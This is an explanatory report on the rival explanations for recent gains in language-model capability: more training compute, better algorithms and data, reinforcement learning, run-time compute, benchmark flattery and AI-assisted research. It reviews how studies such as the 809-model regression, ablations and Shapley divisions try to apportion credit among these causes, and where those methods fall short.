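# Why AI systems have improved: rival causal explanations and how to test developers' own accounts

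## What has to be explained, and why the cause matters

Large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have become much more capable since 2022. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes systems that in 2025 solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist. Leading systems still failed at some tasks that look simple, such as counting the objects in an image. Researchers broadly agree that the gains are large, but agree much less on what produced them. Over the same period, developers bought more computing power, improved their methods and data, let models work longer on each question and, lately, put AI systems to work on AI research itself. The companies publish only part of what they know about their own models, so outsiders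 usually have to judge a company's explanation for a jump in ability on incomplete evidence.

### How developers make and run a model

A language model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers begin by gathering text, images and computer code, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and unwanted material. During pretraining, the network predicts what comes next in this data, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each error to improve similar predictions. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining and later training stages, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

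Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular aptitude for following instructions, which post-training adds. Developers may train the model further on examples from one field, such as radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. People can score the answers, or an automatic check can test whether a mathematical result matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests.

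Models also use compute after training, when they answer users' questions. A model can write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers, and longer chains use more run-time compute. Reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released in September 2024, have had extra training to reason this way well. Developers then place the model inside a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code break a large project into a series of tasks that a model can handle.

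A test score therefore reflects the whole assembly. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks before the real test, to choose a suitable harness and to remove failures unrelated to the model's ability. A rise in the final score does not by itself show which stage improved.

### Two measures of the gains

Any single benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) makes a poor record of several years' progress. Early models score close to zero on a hard one, and within years or even months the leading models score close to full marks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They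 assume that each model has a capability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and that the model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α(C − D) comes to 2, the expected score is 88%; if it comes to −2, the expected score is 12%.

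A fitting program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the recorded scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models have been scored on several of the same benchmarks, the method can also compare two models that have no benchmark in common. It assumes that one number can represent a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues concede is false. In their results, for example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images.

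The units of the index are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). In its data of 1 September 2026, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126 and the highest scorer, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), scores 162, with a 90% interval of roughly 159 to 166. Progress has also accelerated, though the size of the acceleration depends on how the record is divided. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis divided the record by date instead of by type of model, and found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards.

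METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the length of a job. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has timed skilled professionals it hired to do most of them. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human working time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

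People often misread the horizon, which measures how difficult the work is, not how long the AI system can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the system succeeds in half its attempts at every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon METR gives in this explanation as about 2 hours 17 minutes, got about a third of the tasks near that length right every time, about a third wrong every time, and the rest right only some of the time. The human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be, and someone who already knows the code would need less time.

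By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the tasks to measure well, and METR marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, appeared in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the headline figures from The Information, a technology news outlet. It reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In February, Bengio and colleagues had cited a doubling time of about seven months. The newer figures are second-hand and deserve some caution.

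They also apply mainly to work that a computer can check. METR's update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the benchmark suggests, and that at OpenAI they have grown much more slowly than the forecasts predict.

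The ECI and the time horizon agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and when Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months, which is close to the latest reported figure. This agreement is decent evidence that the gains on checkable tasks are real and large, but it can't show what caused them, because neither measure contains information on how developers built the models.

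### The candidate causes

Seven explanations are in play:

- Developers have spent more training compute on each new generation of models.
- Better algorithms let a model reach the same performance with less training compute.
- Better data do the same, including data from distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.
- Reinforcement learning has made models better at solving problems, above all where a computer can check the answer.
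- More run-time compute gets better answers out of a finished model.
- Flattering tests make scores rise faster than ability, because developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks or because test questions have found their way into the training data (contamination).
- AI tools speed up AI research, so that other improvements arrive sooner.

Much of the difficulty arises because these causes overlap. RL uses training compute. A reasoning model's results come from RL and run-time compute together, and how much credit each gets depends on the formula chosen to divide it. AI research tools raise scores indirectly, by helping people find better algorithms or prepare better data, so the same gain can correctly be attributed both to better algorithms and to AI speeding up the research.

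Timing does not distinguish between the candidate causes either. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration in its index roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of RL. But Second Thoughts estimates that the world's AI computing capacity had also grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Bengio and colleagues conclude that since January 2025 the improvements have come increasingly from post-training and run-time compute, while larger training runs have continued to help. That is a reasonable reading of the public record, but it does not establish how much each factor contributed.

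### Who explains the gains, and what they can see

Developers explain why their models have improved in system cards (the reports they publish with a model on its abilities, tests and risks), separate risk reports and blog posts. They know how much compute they used, what data went in and which experiments failed, and they have models that nobody outside the company has tried. But they are not free to publish everything they know, and perhaps do not want to. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that a full account of what drives the company's progress would be commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster.

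Epoch AI works mostly from the public record: benchmark scores, release dates and estimates of training compute. According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, which gives its writers' own views, outsiders often do not know a model's training compute and have too little public data on post-training to work out a trend. Published estimates of how fast software reduces the compute needed for pretraining range from about 1.1 times a year, which is near-stagnation, to 300 times a year.

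MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trains its own small models. This lets it run ablations, which are experiments that remove or swap one ingredient and measure what changes. The public record contains no such experiments. The drawback is scale, since the experiments discussed in the same essay used at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP to support conclusions about training runs of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a hundred thousand times larger.

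METR mostly tests models that are already public, but in 2026 Anthropic gave it interviews with staff and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) redacts, at Anthropic's request, most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

### What depends on the answer

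Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate a past trend. Ho and colleagues, who extend theirs to October 2028, warn that this method ignores what drives the trend. If growth in training compute stalls for lack of money, chips or electricity, progress will slow sharply if compute produced most of the past gains, but continue if algorithms and data did. The best guess in the Epoch AI essay is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, a developer whose compute stayed fixed would still gain as much in a year as from a tenfold increase in compute, or as much as from a doubling at the low end of the interval. Even this may be too optimistic, because some algorithmic improvements help mainly in larger training runs, so a stall in compute would also slow the gains from software.

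Rules that rely on training compute have a related problem. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This threshold works as long as ability follows compute. A developer could match a model at the threshold using only 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after one year if efficiency improves tenfold a year, or after more than three years if it doubles each year. Extra run-time compute also makes a model more capable without counting toward the threshold.

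The cause also determines how long a leader stays ahead. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and the first Chinese model to pass that mark, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, did so eight months later, in April 2026. If a lead comes from a stock of chips, rivals without them stay behind, but if it comes from ideas, it lasts only until somebody copies or rediscovers them. Distillation can shorten that time. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art system. Because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, it helps followers catch up but does not by itself advance the frontier. The true gap may also be longer than eight months, since Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively.

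Some safety policies set thresholds that depend on what caused the progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models grow more capable, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research by AI. A doubling of progress can cross that threshold if AI systems caused it, but not if the company bought more chips or hired more researchers. A developer therefore has an incentive to credit its human staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

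## How a gain is divided among its causes

Researchers need a common unit to compare a larger training run with a better algorithm, and most use training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sets out how to express any improvement in this unit. Researchers train two models with the same compute C, one with the improvement and one without, and measure the performance of each. They then estimate C′, the compute that the unimproved model would have needed to match the improved one. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. If the improved model performs as well as an unimproved one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

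Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from all other improvements. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. Training compute itself grew about 300,000 times, which leaves a factor of 25 for better algorithms.

The same improvement can have different gains on different tasks. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of training a model on human examples and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tests, and none on many others. Because the gain can also change with the size of the training run, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function f(C), where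 a run with the new algorithm and compute C/f(C) matches a run with the old algorithm and compute C. A single figure such as "7 times" is the value of this function at one amount of compute.

Researchers usually approximate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

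### Regression over released models

One way to separate the causes is to collect many released models and find the equation that best predicts their scores. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Their equation is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε.

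Here y is the score as a fraction, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, which straightens the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow. On the right, c is the training compute and β₀ is a constant. The term δ takes one value for each release period, and ν takes one for each developer. The residual ε is what remains unexplained for the individual model.

Comparing any of these effects with β converts it into an equivalent increase in compute. In this study, ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, while release in the last of three periods instead of the first added 0.69. The later release was therefore equivalent to using about 7.5 times the compute (10<sup>0.69/0.79</sup>).

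The method works on real products at full size, including all of their developers' techniques. It shows how scores vary with compute among models from the same period and developer, but it is harder to establish that compute caused the differences. Compute and release date rise together. If every model from 2023 had used the same compute, and every model from 2025 a hundred times more, no equation could separate the effects of compute and date. The estimate therefore depends on the spread of model sizes within each period, and developers may build their small models differently from their large ones, for instance by distillation.

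The date term also absorbs everything that changed over time and that nobody measured, including better algorithms, cleaner data, improved post-training and contamination. "Algorithmic progress" in such studies therefore often means everything except compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that their regression can't separate better data from algorithms that use the same data better.

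Closed models add a measurement problem, because outsiders often have to guess both factors in the compute formula. Mertens and colleagues took estimates for leading closed models from LifeArchitect.ai, an independent website. With β at 0.79, an estimate ten times too high would wrongly assign 0.79 of log-odds to that model's compute. Random errors across many models instead blur the relationship, which makes β too small and understates the role of compute.

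Better records would not solve a deeper problem, which is that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing, in small experiments, how good their algorithms are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines how this affects the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which assumed that efficiency grew exponentially with the calendar date and was the same for every developer. If developers with better algorithms also gather more data, the regression attributes some of the gain from algorithms to data, and its estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. But a developer with much better algorithms might beat its rivals with a modest dataset and see no reason to collect more, in which case the estimate is too high.

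Whitfill has some evidence for the second case. In experiments that held the algorithms fixed, the exponent that links data to performance was about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Ho and colleagues divide by this exponent to calculate their rate of algorithmic progress, so the rate could be about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data. In a simulation with true progress set at 45% a year, the regression returned 16.5% when data and hidden algorithm quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much hidden variation Whitfill assumed.

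The developer term in Mertens and colleagues' equation removes part of this bias, because it accounts for any lasting advantage a developer has. It cannot account for a developer that finds a better method one year and changes its spending as a result. Removing the rest of the bias would require compute to vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of the algorithms, as it would in an experiment that assigned compute at random.

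The paper behind the ECI tries a partial cure. There, Ho and colleagues write capability as

C = k ln(F) + b,

where C is now the capability score, F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimate k only within families of models that share a recipe, so that b stays constant while compute varies. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. Depending on which family supplied k, the compute needed for a given capability fell 4, 5 or 20 times a year. This design avoids much of the selection problem, but twelve models from one developer have to stand in for the whole industry.

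### Ablation

An ablation avoids these problems because the experimenters decide what changes, so release date and developer can't confound the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues trained a small transformer (the network design behind today's language models) with 3.6 million parameters. They then swapped individual components for alternatives, many of them older, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error on unseen text. Each result is causal for that component in that model at that size.

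Small-scale ablations can understate gains in much larger models, where some components help more. The ablations account for less than a tenfold gain, while the 2024 regression implies a 22,000-fold gain.

A fair comparison also requires giving each version settings that suit it, above all the learning rate, which controls how far training adjusts the model at each step. Researchers long thought that SGD, an older training method, was inherently worse for transformers than its successor Adam. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that found only a very small gap between the two with the right settings.

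Ablations also cover only what the experimenters know about and can test. Gundlach and colleagues didn't ablate the training data, partly because prediction error depends on the text, which makes results from different datasets hard to compare. Researchers outside a company also can't ablate an ingredient that the company has kept secret.

### Comparison at a fixed level of performance

A third design fixes a level of performance and tracks the compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current interest in neural networks. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute to match it, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations per pass. Better data can't explain the gain, because the networks learned from the same collection of images.

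Even this comparison depends on when the original developers stopped training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. Their own choices also affected the result, since a smoother learning-rate schedule for the newer networks often raised the measured efficiency by two to four times.

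Researchers usually can't repeat the training of large language models, so they look for released models with similar scores and compare estimates of their compute. The whole trend then depends on a few data points, which can produce absurd results. In an example from the essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, in a year.

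Distillation distorts the comparison in another way. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency because the count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Even without distillation, a fixed-performance comparison measures how quickly the compute needed for an existing ability falls, which may not help much in explaining how developers reach new ones. Hernandez and Brown thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they measured.

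### Why the shares are not unique

Even perfect experiments wouldn't settle how much credit each cause deserves. In an invented example, a model scores 20 on a test. It would score 50 with more compute alone, 30 with a new algorithm alone, and 80 with both. Of the total gain of 60 points, compute adds 30 on its own and the algorithm adds 10 on its own. The other 20 appear only when the two are combined.

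If the developer adds compute first, compute contributes 30 points (from 20 to 50) and the algorithm contributes 30 (from 50 to 80). If the algorithm comes first, it contributes 10 points and compute contributes 50. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among several players, averages each cause's contribution over all possible orders.

| Order of introduction | Points from compute | Points from the algorithm |
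|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 30 | 30 |
| Algorithm first | 50 | 10 |
| Shapley division (average) | 40 | 20 |

Compute's share is therefore half, five-sixths or two-thirds of the same gain, depending on the method. The parts of the Shapley division always add up to the total, and it doesn't favour whichever cause came first. But it is a convention for splitting the 20 joint points, and no experiment could show that it is right. With seven causes, it averages over 5,040 orders, nearly all of which never happened. It is often more useful to ask what the score would have been without one of the causes. It would have been 30 without the extra compute and 50 without the algorithm, whichever came first.

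Ablations run into the same problem. Removing compute from the finished model lowers its score by 50 points, and removing the algorithm lowers it by 30, so the two get credit for 80 points of a 60-point gain. Gundlach and colleagues found a real case. When they multiplied the gains from the individual changes between an LSTM (an older network design) and a modern transformer, they got 21.7, but the measured gain from all the changes together was 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in the original Model T, so the test would overstate how much engines have improved.

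The share credited to compute also depends on the scale of measurement. From the 2024 regression, Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while training compute grew about a million-fold. If the two simply multiply, their logarithms add, so the order no longer matters and compute accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues also ran a Shapley division of the improvement in prediction itself, which assigned 81% to larger models and datasets between a 2012 network and GPT-3, and 93% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. The three comparisons cover different periods, and the last two divide a different quantity from the first, so a percentage for "the contribution of compute" means little without the measure and the two endpoints.

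### Differences, growth and acceleration

People often conflate three questions: why some models are better than others, why the best models have improved, and why they have recently improved faster. The answers can differ even within one dataset. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, compute explains about a third of the differences among all 809 models. It explains more than the whole gain between the best early model and the best late one, because other factors lowered the later model's score. Compute explains less across the full set because many of the models are variants of the same base model and have the same compute figure, so compute can't explain the differences between them. At the frontier, compute grew several thousandfold.

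Growth in capability depends on how strong each cause is and how fast it changes. In the equation C = k ln(F) + b, yearly growth in capability equals k times the yearly growth in ln(F), plus the yearly growth in b. On the original scale of the ECI paper, where the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about one unit, the best models gained 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that they would have gained about 0.3 with compute held fixed, which leaves about 0.25 for compute. But the fixed-compute figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so better algorithms and data might account for anywhere from less than a fifth to about nine-tenths of the growth.

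A cause can explain an acceleration only if its own pace has changed. Because capability depends on the logarithm of compute, a developer that quadruples its compute every year gets the same number of points from it every year. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year, 8 from compute and 2 from algorithms, and later by 14 points a year, 8 from compute and 6 from algorithms. Compute still explains most of the growth, at 57%, but none of the acceleration. So evidence that compute accounts for most progress at the frontier neither supports nor rules out the claim that AI tools caused a recent speed-up. Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research concerns the acceleration.

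Before explaining an acceleration, researchers have to establish that there was one. A common measure is the slope ratio, the recent rate of improvement divided by the earlier rate. For the ECI's acceleration in April 2024, Ho and colleagues put it at 1.95, just under their threshold of 2. When they tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average. A slope ratio near 2 is therefore weak evidence of acceleration on its own, though it is a reason to look more closely.

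It is harder still to show that algorithmic progress in particular has sped up. The 2024 study compared the rates before and after each of several cutoff years and found a pronounced difference only for 2017, though the data were too sparse to rule out smaller changes. The choice of baseline can also create a trend. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers that differ only in training compute and all include one refinement, worth a constant factor of two. The series shows no algorithmic progress when measured against an ordinary modern transformer, but about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. If developers started to increase compute faster, the second figure would rise too, and algorithmic progress would appear to accelerate without any new invention.

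## More training compute

The simplest explanation is that the best models have improved because developers used more compute to train them. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, scale is the main factor in AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of fourfold to sixfold). At that rate it doubles every five months, and it has risen about 10,000-fold in total. "Frontier" here means the models with the most training compute, which are not always the most capable ones.

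Most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5 times a year, while each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance a year since 2023. Together, these rates give roughly fivefold growth a year (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2). Developers have run more chips at once and for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year, but that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. At that rate, developers would reach the limit around 2027.

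### Scaling laws

Developers were willing to pay for more compute because they could roughly predict the results. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve, called a power law, as parameters, data and compute grew. The curve held over many orders of magnitude, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), so a developer could train small, cheap models and extrapolate to the error of a very expensive one. But the returns diminish. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that each doubling of the parameters or the data lowers the error by only a few percent, so steady improvement needs exponential growth in compute.

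Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending extra compute mainly on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 a team at DeepMind repeated the analysis with larger models and a more careful training setup, and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their formula was

prediction error = E + a/N<sup>p</sup> + b/D<sup>q</sup>,

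where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, p and q are constants fitted to the experiments. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. If a developer enlarges only N, the data term stays where it was and limits the gain. By this analysis, GPT-3 and other large models of its time had too little training data for their size.

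Scaling laws describe errors in predicting text, so the case for compute also requires evidence that lower error leads to greater ability. Ho and colleagues provide some, having found that capability scores in their index rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Diminishing returns could still shrink the advantage of having more compute than rivals. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than its rivals' will eventually have little advantage in capability.

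### Evidence from 809 models

Neil Thompson also co-wrote the study that makes the most detailed case so far that compute drives progress at the frontier. In it, Mertens and colleagues applied the regression from the previous section to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took most of their MMLU-Pro scores from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and added closed models from other sources.

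To explain progress at the frontier, they compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Corrected for lucky guesses, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. By their estimates, training compute rose about 5,000-fold between the two models. Since 5,000 is about 10<sup>3.7</sup> and each tenfold increase added 0.79 to the log-odds, compute contributed 3.7 × 0.79, or about 2.9. Progress shared by the whole field had the same effect as 7.5 times the compute, or about 10<sup>0.88</sup>, so it contributed 0.88 × 0.79, or about 0.7.

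| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute (about 5,000 times) | +2.9 |
| Shared progress (worth 7.5 times the compute) | +0.7 |
| Developer (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 |
| The individual model | −1.3 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | +2.5 |

The extra compute alone would have raised Llama 2 70B's score from 30% to about 89%, and shared progress alone would have raised it to about 46%. The negative entry means GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's other models.

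The study's headline figure, that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance, refers to shares of each model's score, not of the improvement from one model to another. For each model, Mertens and colleagues added up the contributions in their equation and calculated compute's share of the total, which was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the level from which compute is counted. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the count starts near 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, about a millionth of what Llama 2 70B used.

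Below the frontier, compute mattered much less. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell about 50-fold, from 10<sup>23.1</sup> FLOP for a Google model to 10<sup>21.4</sup> for an Nvidia model. It fell almost 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included. Developers also differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. Microsoft, whose models in the data are mostly smaller ones, was about 61 times as efficient as the small developers used as the baseline, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient. Within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

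Mertens and colleagues call these differences "secret sauce" and conclude that they mainly help developers improve small models. They think a developer is unlikely to stay ahead at the frontier without better access to compute. But their estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the data can't show whether the companies with the most capable closed models have an efficiency advantage.

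### How well the result holds up

The frontier result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues use a third-party figure of 10<sup>27.6</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which is probably far too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, they performed between 1.2 and 5.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The third-party figure is roughly 7 to 30 times higher. The first model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in Epoch AI's dataset was xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, which Epoch AI puts at only 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

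With the lower figures for GPT-4.5 and the same slope of 0.79, compute would have contributed 1.7 to 2.2 of the 2.5 log-odds gain. That is still most of the gain, whereas the higher figures implied more than all of it. Much of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would also disappear.

The slope is uncertain too. Mertens and colleagues repeated the regression on the 122 models from major developers, and then separately on the smallest half and the largest half of those models. Their coefficients give the following results.

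| Models | Log-odds per tenfold compute | Shared progress, as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.79 | 7.5 |
| 122 from major developers | 0.89 | 2.2 (not significant) |
| 61 with less compute | 1.10 | 1.7 (not significant) |
| 61 with more compute | 0.47 | 51 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to the frontier, and it shows the weakest effect for compute and the strongest for shared progress. With a slope of 0.47 and the lower estimates for GPT-4.5, compute would account for 1.0 to 1.3 log-odds, or about 40–50% of the gain. This is a rough check, because a proper correction would re-estimate the whole equation with better compute figures. Errors in the current figures may also have flattened the slope among large models, many of which are closed. Still, the conclusion that compute explains nearly all frontier progress depends on choices that reasonable researchers could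 make differently.

The choice of benchmark matters less. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, compute remained the main driver at the frontier, though shared progress was equivalent to 11 times the compute instead of 7.5 times. Both benchmarks consist of short questions with known answers, so neither covers the long software projects on which AI agents have recently improved so much.

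A more serious omission is that the formula 6 × parameters × tokens misses most of the compute used for RL and all run-time compute. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest factor. Their data end in March 2025, about six months after the first reasoning model came out, so the study covers the period when pretraining dominated and very little of what followed.

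### Why GPT-5 was better with less compute

The best-known counterexample is GPT-5, which came out a few months later. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Until then, OpenAI had trained each whole-number version of GPT with about a hundred times more compute than the one before.

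GPT-5 also fits a wider pattern. Most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, although the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, which would compound to about 56-fold. In a statement that the blogger Simon Willison reproduced, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model.

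Epoch AI's main explanation is that OpenAI could improve its models for less money by scaling up post-training instead of pretraining. Developers had typically used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for training reasoning models made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining one. Epoch AI roughly illustrates this by suggesting that $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training could match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time, and its competitors were already ahead in coding.

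Limited chip supply may also explain why GPT-5 did not continue the hundredfold trend. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, relays estimates by Josh You of Epoch AI. Continuing the trend would have taken about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and so at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, so it would have had to commit about half of them to a single run for three months, even though it also needed many to serve customers and run experiments. OpenAI had already split GPT-4.5's training across several clusters because no single one was large enough, according to its chief system architect, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*.

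If these explanations are right, pretraining still worked but had become worse value for money. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* tested whether it still worked by extrapolating from Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which came out within eight months of one another and so probably differ little in their algorithms. It found that GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as its extra compute predicted, assuming that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute. Mertens and colleagues' data imply about 190 times, in which case GPT-4.5 appears to have improved less than predicted. Whether GPT-4.5 kept to the trend therefore depends on a compute figure that OpenAI has not disclosed.

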